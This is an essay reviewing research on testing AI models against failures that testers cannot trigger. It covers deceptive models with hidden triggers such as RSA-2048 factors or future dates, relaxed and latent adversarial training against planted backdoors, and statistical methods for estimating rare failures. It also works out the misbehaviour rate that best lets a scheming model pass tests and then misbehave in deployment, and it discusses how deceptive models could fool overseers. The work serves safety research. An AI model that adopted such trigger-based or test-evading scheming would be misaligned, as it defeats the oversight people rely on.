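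The condition can also be a date. Hubinger's example is a model that behaves unacceptably when the year is 2030. If a stated date is enough to trigger the behavior, a tester can enter "2030" and observe the result. Testing is much harder if the model responds only to better evidence, such as a year of consistent news from hundreds of outlets, because somebody would have to write all that news.

Testers can miss a trigger as simple as a date if they do not know to try it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and other researchers made a model behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training did not reliably remove this behavior and could even strengthen it, possibly because training on inputs that resemble the trigger teaches a model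 to distinguish them from the real one.

A model may register that time has passed without being given a date. *Dated Data* (2024) measured language models' perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on New York Times articles from different months. For each model tested on these articles, perplexity rose for those from early 2020, by which time the last web pages in its training data had been collected. A model's predictions therefore differ measurably on later news, even if no article gives the date. The measurements compare whole months of articles, so they do not show that a model could date a single headline. They also do not show that any model behaved differently because of the change.

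Companies usually release a model some months after its training data end, so testers can show it real news from those months. If the model misbehaves whenever its input describes events from after its training, testers have a fair chance of seeing it. They have no real news to test with if the trigger is an event in 2030.

Other conditions may be impossible to meet. Hubinger's 2019 example was an input that contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody could show at the time that such a proof existed, so an adversary could not show that the model would ever misbehave. With RSA-2048, by contrast, an adversary can prove that the number has factors without knowing them, because mathematicians have shown that it is not prime.

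That changed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Testers now have the input that Hubinger said might not exist, though it may be too long to fit in a prompt.

One example of an input testers cannot produce is a file whose SHA-512 fingerprint is all zeros. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any file into 512 bits. Researchers strongly suspect that a file with an all-zero fingerprint exists, but nobody has proved it, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

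### Is the example too contrived?

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a model with a rule about RSA-2048, and Christiano introduced the example as a silly one. Training doesn't reward a model for checking a condition that never occurs during training, and the bias towards simple functions also makes such a rule less likely.

The argument requires only a condition that testers cannot imitate well enough, such as a real opportunity to take control, so it does not depend on that number. To tell a real opportunity from a staged one, a model needs evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test) but no mathematics. The RSA-2048 example is useful for checking proposed remedies because it removes any doubt about whether a cleverer tester could have staged the condition. A remedy that works only if someone can produce the triggering input clearly fails in this example.

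Christiano has also given a reason to be optimistic about looking inside models. Training can make part of a model good at something, including sabotage, only if that part is active on the training inputs. A competent harmful response therefore has to rely on parts that also work during training, and the model has to keep checking whether to produce that response. The model with the RSA-2048 rule, for example, runs its check on every input. An investigator who could read the model well enough would find this check without needing an input that passes it.

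This is a good argument about flaws that arise in training, though they can still be hard to find. But someone who plants a flaw on purpose can also hide it, and cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, there are some triggers that no efficient test can find.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano proposes making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe an input on which the model would misbehave, instead of producing one. The description is a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, who may be a person with AI assistance, then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description. If the overseer expects bad behaviour, the developer penalises the model in training. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training.

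The overseer looks only for unacceptable behaviour, which is a narrower category than poor performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. For example, it is acceptable for the assistant to overlook a weak bolt because it misread a table, but not to notice the bolt and conceal it. Under the standard Christiano wants, a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward would be good enough, and behaving acceptably would not make its task much harder.

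Christiano also sets two requirements for the pseudo-inputs themselves:

- It must still be easy enough for a model to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input.
- If there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

Letting the adversary use more descriptions makes failures easier to find, but it also makes it harder for any model to pass. For example, no model could behave well on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the description assumes that the model behaves badly. Christiano would therefore allow descriptions such as "an input that contains X" and forbid those that assume the failure.

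Hubinger thought that this line might be hard to draw, and proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true. Let x be an input that the model receives in use, and let "bad" mean that it behaves unacceptably on x. Then

P(bad) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(bad | α).

P(α) is the probability that an input x fits the description α, and P(bad | α) is the probability of unacceptable behaviour on an input that fits. The adversary looks for the description for which the product of these probabilities is largest. The overseer estimates both probabilities, and the product of the estimates is the penalty. An absurd description results in only a small penalty because its probability is tiny.

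### A worked example

To keep the numbers readable, let x be everything the engineering assistant receives in one year. Suppose the adversary offers three descriptions and the overseer gives the following made-up estimates.

| Description | P(α) | P(bad given α) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for help hiding a defect from inspectors | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A customer supplies a working design for a self-copying machine | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
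| An input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The self-copying machine has the largest product, so the penalty is 0.003. The developer trains the assistant to reduce it, without anyone producing the design at this or any later step. Suppose the overseer now puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour with the machine at 0.02. The product falls to 0.0002, the hidden defect becomes the largest risk, and the next round of training concentrates on that.

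The product in the last row may understate the risk from the model as a whole. It is the smallest of the three, even though the overseer is certain that the factors would make the assistant misbehave. That may be right as an estimate of the risk from one rule in one year. But if training produced one hidden condition for bad behaviour, it may well have produced others, and the product doesn't include them.

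The formula can also understate the total risk. Each product is the chance that a described situation occurs and the assistant misbehaves in it, so no product can exceed P(bad). Suppose there are a thousand separate situations, each with a product of 0.0001. The maximum is 0.0001, but together they could add up to 0.1. The adversary could get the right total by combining them into one description, "any of these thousand situations", but only if it knew about all of them.

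The description "any input at all" is the other extreme. It has a probability of 1, so its product is exactly P(bad), but it is useless because the overseer has to estimate the quantity that the procedure was supposed to find. A good description narrows the question enough for the overseer to answer it, without leaving out the cases in which the model would fail.

### Judging a case that nobody can sample

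The procedure depends on the overseer's estimates, such as the 0.3 for the self-copying machine. The overseer has to work out this number from how the assistant functions, because it cannot try the assistant on working designs. Doing so comes close to calculating a model's behaviour from its internal structure.

Hubinger gives two reasons why this might be possible. First, the overseer only has to determine whether the model would behave unacceptably on the missing inputs, not answer every question about them. Second, a condition can change the model's behaviour only if the model can detect it. If the assistant cannot tell a working design from a good fake, its response to fakes is a fair guide to its response to the real thing. If it can, the overseer has to discover this and ask how it would affect the assistant's behaviour.

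To make sure the overseer can find out, Hubinger proposes building it from the model itself through "amplification", which means making a more capable system out of a model, for instance by letting a person consult many copies of it. The amplified system should have access to all the information the model has, including any condition the model checks for. It serves as both the adversary and the overseer, and it estimates how likely each situation is to occur.

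This is a worry because a deceptive model would be helping to judge itself. Hubinger divides the difficulty into two problems. The "recursion problem" is how to keep the amplified system honest when the model inside it may not be. The "oversight problem" is how even an honest amplified system can detect and correct a flaw in a model that may be hard to interpret.

Hubinger suggests addressing the recursion problem by keeping earlier versions of the model. If the developer trusted last week's version, that version can oversee this week's. If a flaw turns up, the overseer can search the saved versions for the point where it appeared, and the developer can retrain from just before then. This works only if a model cannot go from being trustworthy to being able to fool its overseer between two checks.

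Oversight depends on transparency tools, which are methods for reading what happens inside a model, and on how well those tools work if the model's workings are misleading. A developer who trains a model by penalising whatever the overseer reports may get a model that behaves well, or one whose bad behaviour the overseer no longer notices. Hubinger accepts this concern but thinks it manageable, because the overseer has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. Before then, training may produce a way past the overseer by chance, but the model is not trying to find one. This approach makes early detection essential and offers little help with a model that is already deceptive when the developer begins.

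Some descriptions fit no possible input. For example, an adversary might report that the model would misbehave if shown a valid proof that 0 equals 1. The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* treat it as fair to fault a model for a sinister condition even if the tester cannot meet it. Their example is an AI that would kill all humans if it received the solution to a certain logic puzzle. Hubinger's penalty is more lenient because an impossible situation has zero probability and so adds nothing to the penalty.

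When nobody knows whether a condition can be met, the overseer has to estimate the chance that a solution exists and that someone will find it. That estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose an overseer in 2019 had given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 1 in 100 chance of appearing within ten years. It would have divided the penalty for that trigger by 100, but the proof appeared after seven years. For dangerous conditions whose solvability is unknown, it seems safer to me to follow the research notes and penalise the rule as if someone could meet its condition.

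The same notes say that relaxed adversarial training may also fail, and suggest a fast detector for catastrophes as a fallback. It would watch for unusual activity while the model is in use, and could raise a few false alarms. It does not need the factors of RSA-2048 in advance, because it acts when they appear in an input. But it must recognise the danger in time to stop the model, even though nobody could test it on that input beforehand.

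### Changing activations in place of inputs

Latent adversarial training lets testers simulate the effect of a missing input without describing it. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. Suppose one of these numbers changes from 0 to 1 when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and later layers produce bad behavior when they receive the 1. Testers cannot supply the factors, but they can trigger the same behavior by setting the number to 1 themselves.

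In practice nobody knows which numbers to change, so an algorithm searches for the most damaging change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn on the idea. They divide the network into a first part f, which turns the input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

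min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct output for x, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The adversary adds a disturbance δ, whose size may not exceed a limit ε, to the activations to make the loss as large as possible. The developer then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the total loss over all the training examples. Ordinary adversarial training uses nearly the same formula but disturbs the input x instead. Both methods aim for good behaviour on real inputs, so it does not matter that no attacker could change the activations directly.

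Casper and colleagues tested the method on models in which they had planted hidden flaws with known triggers. They continued training each model on examples without triggers and compared three treatments: disturbing the activations adversarially, disturbing them at random, and ordinary adversarial training. Then they presented the triggers to see how much of the flaw remained.

For a model that recognises objects in pictures, the latent method did best. It improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and resistance to new kinds of attack 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was also 68% in removing flaws triggered by a patch added to the picture, but only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture. The 1.5% figure is probably more relevant, because most of the situations that worry evaluators resemble a natural feature more than a pasted patch.

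The results for language were less consistent. In a model that classifies texts by whether they describe injuries, the latent method improved on ordinary adversarial training by about 1%. In two experiments with different training data, the researchers planted the same triggers in a model that generates text. The latent method removed them better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. Under some settings, all three treatments entrenched a flaw. A developer without the triggers could not have told which of these had happened.

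### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version, in which the adversary looks for a disturbance that makes the model produce a particular kind of harmful response. The developer then trains the model to respond harmlessly despite the disturbance. The developer needs examples of the harm but doesn't need to know what triggers it. This suits the engineering company, which can describe bad advice far more easily than it can produce a working design.

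They tried this on five language models in which other researchers had planted flaws that produced harmful answers when a certain keyword appeared. A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. One flawed model scored −12.9 when the keyword was present. Ordinary training on preferred answers raised this to −8.7, and adding the latent method raised it to 2.7. In all five models, the latent method removed much more of the flaw than ordinary training did, and it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

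The treatment did not always remove the whole flaw. One treated model scored 3.9 without its keyword and about 0 with it, so the keyword still made its answers worse. Results usually improved a little more when the trainers had rough guesses at the keywords. Even a partial idea of the missing input can therefore help, which is somewhat encouraging for a company that knows roughly what a self-copying machine would involve.

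In a related experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, the method also needed about 36 times fewer GPU hours than a strong form of adversarial training and did as well or better on nearly every measure. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the problem of models with hidden triggers, but they acknowledge that their results do not confirm that it removes the mechanisms behind the bad behaviour.

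Testers have reasons to be cautious about that solution. Researchers had planted the flaws, the triggers were short keywords, and the developers knew what sort of harm to look for. A flaw that developed during training might be spread more widely through the network, or cause behaviour that nobody had thought to collect examples of. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, so applying the results to leading systems means extrapolating to larger models.

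Later work has tried simpler disturbances. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) first identifies layers in which a disturbance easily undermines a model's safety training. It then adds random disturbances to those layers while training the model to keep giving its original response. This takes only 20 training steps, and the researchers then blend the new model with the old one to preserve its general abilities. They test the result on further disturbances of the same kind, which gives evidence about whether safety training survives small internal changes, but not about whether a hidden trigger is gone. The two 2024 studies address hidden triggers more directly, and as of 2026 they remain the better guide to what the method could do about an input testers cannot produce.

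### Activations that no input produces

The adversary in latent training can create internal states that no real input would cause. Casper and colleagues see this as the source of the method's promise, since it lets the adversary go beyond the inputs that developers can find. But a failure under disturbance may therefore be a false alarm. To warn a customer about sabotage, for example, the assistant has to represent what a saboteur would do. A large enough disturbance might turn that representation into the assistant's own plan, and training against this failure could make the assistant worse at spotting saboteurs. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping each activation within the range that occurs on ordinary inputs.

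False alarms reduce performance somewhat, but a missed trigger is more serious. The adversary can change the activations only up to the limit ε, which Casper and colleagues find hard to interpret or to choose on principle. If the assistant behaves well under every disturbance the search tries, the result covers the factors of RSA-2048 only when they would produce activations within the limit and the search really found the worst disturbance.

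A larger limit covers more states, but it also includes more that no input could produce, and at some point no useful model can behave well in all of them. Christiano's two requirements conflict in the same way, though they concern descriptions rather than disturbances. Nobody can measure the right limit for a missing input, because that would require running the model on that input and recording its activations. The researchers who planted keywords could check their work by typing the keyword after training, but testers can't do the same for RSA-2048 until someone publishes the factors.

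## How far do clean test results extend to much heavier use?

Testers can sometimes sample ordinary inputs instead of searching for strange ones. None of the 1,000 customer project descriptions in the company's random sample drew harmful advice from the assistant, but customers will send a million more over the next year. If both sets come from the same distribution, testing and use differ only in volume. This is the easiest case for extending a test result, but 1,000 clean tests are still weak evidence about a million uses.

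### The chance of at least one failure

Assume that every input, in testing or in use, has the same unknown chance of causing a failure, and that one outcome does not affect another. Let p be the chance that the assistant handles an input well, m the number of clean tests and n the number of uses to come. Before testing, the company treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After m clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives p the probability density (m + 1)pᵐ, with most of the weight close to 1. The chance that all n uses go well is the average of pⁿ over that density:

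∫₀¹ pⁿ (m + 1)pᵐ dp = (m + 1) / (m + n + 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of trouble:

P(at least one failure in n uses) = n / (m + n + 1).

| Clean tests (m) | Uses (n) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Hubinger uses this model in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and concludes that a developer is fairly safe only if the tests far outnumber the uses, which is hard to arrange. The developer needs fewer tests if a disaster takes several failures. The uniform prior is also pessimistic. Before any tests, it gives the assistant an even chance of failing on more than half of all inputs, and few companies would test a product they thought that bad.

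The failures may also be deliberate. Hubinger considers a scheming model that cannot tell tests from use, so it misbehaves at random, rarely enough that the first occasion may come after release. Its best strategy is to misbehave at the rate that maximises its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in use. With 1,000 tests and a million uses, that rate is about 7 in a million. The model would have a 99.3% chance of passing all the tests and then a 99.9% chance of misbehaving at some point in use. With a million tests and 1,000 uses, even the best rate would give it only a 0.04% chance of doing both.

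A second calculation uses no prior. If the failure rate is q, the chance of m clean tests in a row is (1 − q)ᵐ, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/m. After m clean tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million clean tests.

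### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even this requirement leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure in 30 years. They show that if an observer starts with no opinion about the software's reliability, and it then runs for some period without failing, it has even odds of lasting that long again. The middle row of the table shows the same result for inputs instead of hours. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, testers would have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

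Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and with 10,000 copies the wait for the first failure would still be 114 years. Testing is more practical for a system that receives inputs slowly and can process them quickly. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, checking for the same level of reliability takes about 1.3 years.

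AI developers can use that method, since they can run many copies of a model and don't have to wait for customers to type. But somebody has to check every answer, as Butler and Finelli point out about their own tests, and AI models receive far more than one input a day.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that a company can need fewer tests if it starts with a more favorable opinion of its product than the uniform prior, but they want evidence for that opinion. One source of evidence is the record of earlier products made by the same method. If n earlier products all met the standard, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last four models all turned out safe, the chance is 5/6, which leaves about a 17% chance that the fifth is not safe. Even this assumes the fifth model resembles the other four in whatever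 made them safe.

Fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not. Retraining an AI model to remove a bad behaviour seems to me at least as risky, because it can change the model's answers to inputs unrelated to that behaviour. The old version's clean test results are then weaker evidence about the new version.

Driverless cars made the problem more widely known. According to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If their death rate were the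 same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far, and about 96 people would die.

Even if nobody had died in the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo's taxis have covered, the upper limit on their death rate would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. This calculation also assumes that every version of the software drives equally safely. Kalra (2016) calculates in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in only six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has already released its product, so the public is taking part in the test.

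### Forecasting from near misses

These calculations use only whether the system passed each test, but how narrowly it passed is also informative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use that information for language models, which are tested on a few hundred or a few thousand queries and then process billions a day.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal nine hundred times and harmful instructions once. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that asking it once draws out a given behaviour. Testers can estimate it by asking the query many times. If they care about one specific sentence, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, which takes a single run. The forecast then has five steps:

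1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each note the share of test queries that score at least as high. The share is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log(share) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set the share to 1/n, find the matching score on the line and convert it back to a probability.

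The second step converts probabilities to scores because a straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually rise above 1, the highest possible probability. The score has no upper limit, and however high it goes, the matching probability stays below 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect that pattern here by analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy is not a proof, and the main support for the line is that it fits the data.

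Suppose the company tests 1,000 project descriptions and calculates, for each, the chance that the assistant writes a particular sentence telling the customer to skip a pressure test. The highest probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. Ten is 1% of 1,000, so the tenth highest serves as an estimate of the highest probability among 100 queries. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the other eight points lie exactly on the line between these two.

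| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | about 1 in 15 |

The first two rows come from the tests and the rest are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score. If the testers had asked each of the 1,000 queries only once, they would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

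Many slightly less dangerous queries add to the risk from the worst one. If 100,000 customers each send one description, the line implies a roughly 10% chance that at least one gets the bad sentence. The formula n/(m + n + 1) gives a 99% chance of a failure. The forecast from the line is much more informative, provided that the line continues beyond the tests.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked this on four Anthropic models, using 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

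A simpler method, the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten. Across all sample sizes tested, the straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's estimates were off by an average factor of about 50, and the baseline's by about 250.

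Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with an average error of a factor of 50. If the two figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A developer who relies on a single forecast has no obvious way to tell whether it is one of the 28%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. So in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether at least one query would produce the keyword more than half the time. They also tested ordinary instructions, such as those that set a model up as a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make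 a model choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the number of test queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, where checking it would be too expensive, but this is a further extrapolation, and it depends on ten points that would differ somewhat in another sample. The method also assumes no distribution shift. Attackers who study a model and adjust their queries break that assumption. A trigger like the factors of RSA-2048 also breaks it, because ordinary queries give no near misses that could be used to forecast the trigger.

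### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another approach reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. Let F be the failure, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be events that come closer and closer to it, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. Then

P(F) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(F | A at the last step).

If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, testers can reach it in five steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. They run 20,000 inputs, score each by how close the system came to failing, and keep the top tenth. They then make slightly altered copies of these, rejecting any that score below the cutoff for that top tenth, until they have 20,000 again, and keep the top tenth of the new batch. The alterations must account for how common each kind of input is, or the result will apply to a different distribution of inputs.

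Structural engineers have used this method, which they call subset simulation, for more than twenty years. Statisticians call nearly the same procedure multilevel splitting. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 this way takes roughly 100,000 runs, while plain sampling takes ten million for an error of 10%.

The saving depends on having a score that changes as the system gets closer to failure. A bridge bends further before it breaks, so engineers can rank loads by how far they bend it. An AI model that behaves perfectly until it sees a particular string may show no such change, in which case the inputs with the top tenth of scores are no closer to causing a failure than the rest.

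*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate the chance that a small language model picks a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. The score is the margin by which that token leads or trails the most likely alternative. Text cannot change by tiny amounts, so the researchers alter the model's activations instead. Earlier researchers had established the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, using more than four billion runs. Even that many runs would produce one of the rarest tokens only about four times.

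They also ask how to grade such estimates. Some common measures break down when a method returns zero, which is exactly what happens when its search finds no failure. Others treat too high and too low as equally bad. Parulekar and Liu give an estimate p of a true probability q the penalty

B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate's penalty is nearly five times the high one's. An honest estimate always has a lower penalty than one exaggerated in either direction.

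The choice of α changed which method won. When the penalties for high and low estimates were balanced, splitting beat the best earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had built that earlier method on the same activations. When low estimates were penalized more, the earlier method won because it tends to overestimate. For a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model, a method that errs on the high side may well be the better choice, even if it is less accurate.

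These results come from very small models that received random sequences of tokens, so they test the mathematics more than they test anything a customer would use. Some of the altered activations may also be ones that no text could produce, as in latent adversarial training.

### Fleets of users

Wang and colleagues studied the whole population of a model's users, in which most are harmless and a fraction η try to get around its safety training. They had one language model attack another over 20 turns of conversation, rewriting its request after each refusal, and a third model judged whether an answer was unsafe. They used the judge's internal activations, rather than a hand-made score, to measure how close each answer came to being unsafe.

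Wang and colleagues' estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average for fleets in which at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Wang and colleagues accept this and describe the result as agreement within the uncertainty of the reference.

I also doubt that the fleet makes the problem as hard as it looks. They calculate the risk for the fleet by multiplying the attackers' success rate by η, the fraction of turns that come from attackers. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and a company could measure a rate like that with a few hundred attempts. Unsafe answers are rare across the fleet mainly because η is small, and we can't learn what η will be by sampling from the model. If a service handles a million turns a day, one in a thousand comes from an attacker,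 and 10% of attacks work, the service will produce about 100 unsafe answers a day. If η is ten times larger, it will produce about 1,000.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that, under its assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times too high. A developer would much rather have a limit on how far the estimate can be too low, which this guarantee does not provide.

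When Wang and colleagues then switched to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42% with the old calibration. It fell to 2.9% after they recalibrated the method on labelled examples of the new attacks. This helps a company that already has such examples, but a company cannot recalibrate this way before the first new attack arrives.

### New kinds of input

More tests, better forecasts and splitting can all extend a result to more inputs of the kinds tested. If the assistant mishandles one ordinary pressure vessel design in a million, these methods give the company a fair chance of discovering the problem before its customers do. They do not extend the result to kinds of input the tests left out, such as a working design for a self-copying machine.

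Suppose a share s of future inputs is of some new kind, and the company knows nothing about how the assistant will handle them. In the worst case it fails on every one. After m clean tests on the old kinds, the company can then say with 95% confidence only that

failure rate ≤ (1 − s) × 3/m + s.

With three million clean tests and one new input in every thousand, the first term is about one in a million and the second is one in a thousand. In a million uses, inputs like those already tested might cause one failure, and new inputs might cause a thousand. Three billion more tests of the old kind would reduce the first term nearly to zero but would not change the second.

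The company can keep s small by replaying recent real conversations as tests or, as Jones and colleagues suggest, by updating its forecasts while the assistant is in use. Both help with gradual changes in what customers ask. To draw better conclusions about the new inputs themselves, the company needs a different kind of evidence, which it could look for inside the model.

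## Can a model's behaviour be calculated without running it?

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to every possible input, including inputs that nobody can write. So in principle, the company could work out from the weights what its assistant would do with a design for a self-copying machine, without having the design. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to develop this kind of calculation for catastrophes. It wants to estimate P(C(M(x)) = 1), the chance that the detector C classifies the output of model M on input x as catastrophic. This would be a mechanistic estimate, meaning that it would be deduced from the structure of M and C and not from sampled runs.

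ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses an example to show how many runs this could save. Suppose that the detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs of the model to see one, but a tester who understood the structure could measure each condition separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the three probabilities.

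Three million runs is the minimum. A million runs contain one case of a one-in-a-million condition on average, and more than a third of the time they contain none. With 100 million runs per condition, each estimate would usually be within about 10% of the truth, and the total of 300 million runs would still be tiny compared with 10¹⁸. Wrongly assuming that the conditions are independent could cause a far larger error. If a single feature of the input causes all three, they occur together, and the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

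*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) applies the same idea to a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers don't know who will be president then, so their fake newspapers from 2032 might not convince it. If they filled in the name and other details at random, a very small share of the newspapers would be convincing. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. An algorithm that found this pattern in the weights could estimate how often it would occur, without anyone having to produce a convincing newspaper. The developer could then train the model to make the pattern rarer.

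### Searching and extrapolating

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four methods of estimating such small probabilities. Parulekar and Liu later tried splitting on the same task. In place of a catastrophe, the task uses a small language model choosing a particular next token, with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model, whereas plain sampling needs 100,000 runs on average to produce even the most likely of these tokens once.

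One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target. It draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the target is more common, and corrects for the change:

P(M(x) = t) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x) if M(x) = t, otherwise 0].

Here t is the target token, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the original distribution and the new one. Suppose a model picks the target exactly when the input contains a certain word, which happens in one input in a million. If testers put the word in half of their inputs, half the runs would produce the target. Each of those would count as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the average would be the correct one in a million. Wu and Hilton tried two versions of this method. One changes how often each token appears, and the other replaces tokens one at a time, which lets it find tokens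 that matter only in combination.

The other group, activation extrapolation, can work without finding an input that produces the target. The better of its two methods splits the model's final activations on each run into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs each run's first part with every run's second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. For example, suppose the target requires the two parts to add up to more than 10. No single run's total exceeds 10, but one run has a first part of 6 and another has a second part of 5, so the method counts that combination as a success.

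The two versions of importance sampling were the most accurate, followed by the combination method and then a simple bell-curve fit, which did hardly better than guessing a constant. The version that changes token frequencies did better on smaller models, and the one that searches for combinations did better on larger ones.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the losing approach because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a suitable input. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 fingerprint of its input, no practical search will find an input with a given 256-bit fingerprint, but treating the fingerprint as random gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The losing approach could also help in training. Developers lower an importance sampling estimate by finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Lowering an estimate that needs no bad inputs would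 be a new way to make a model safer.

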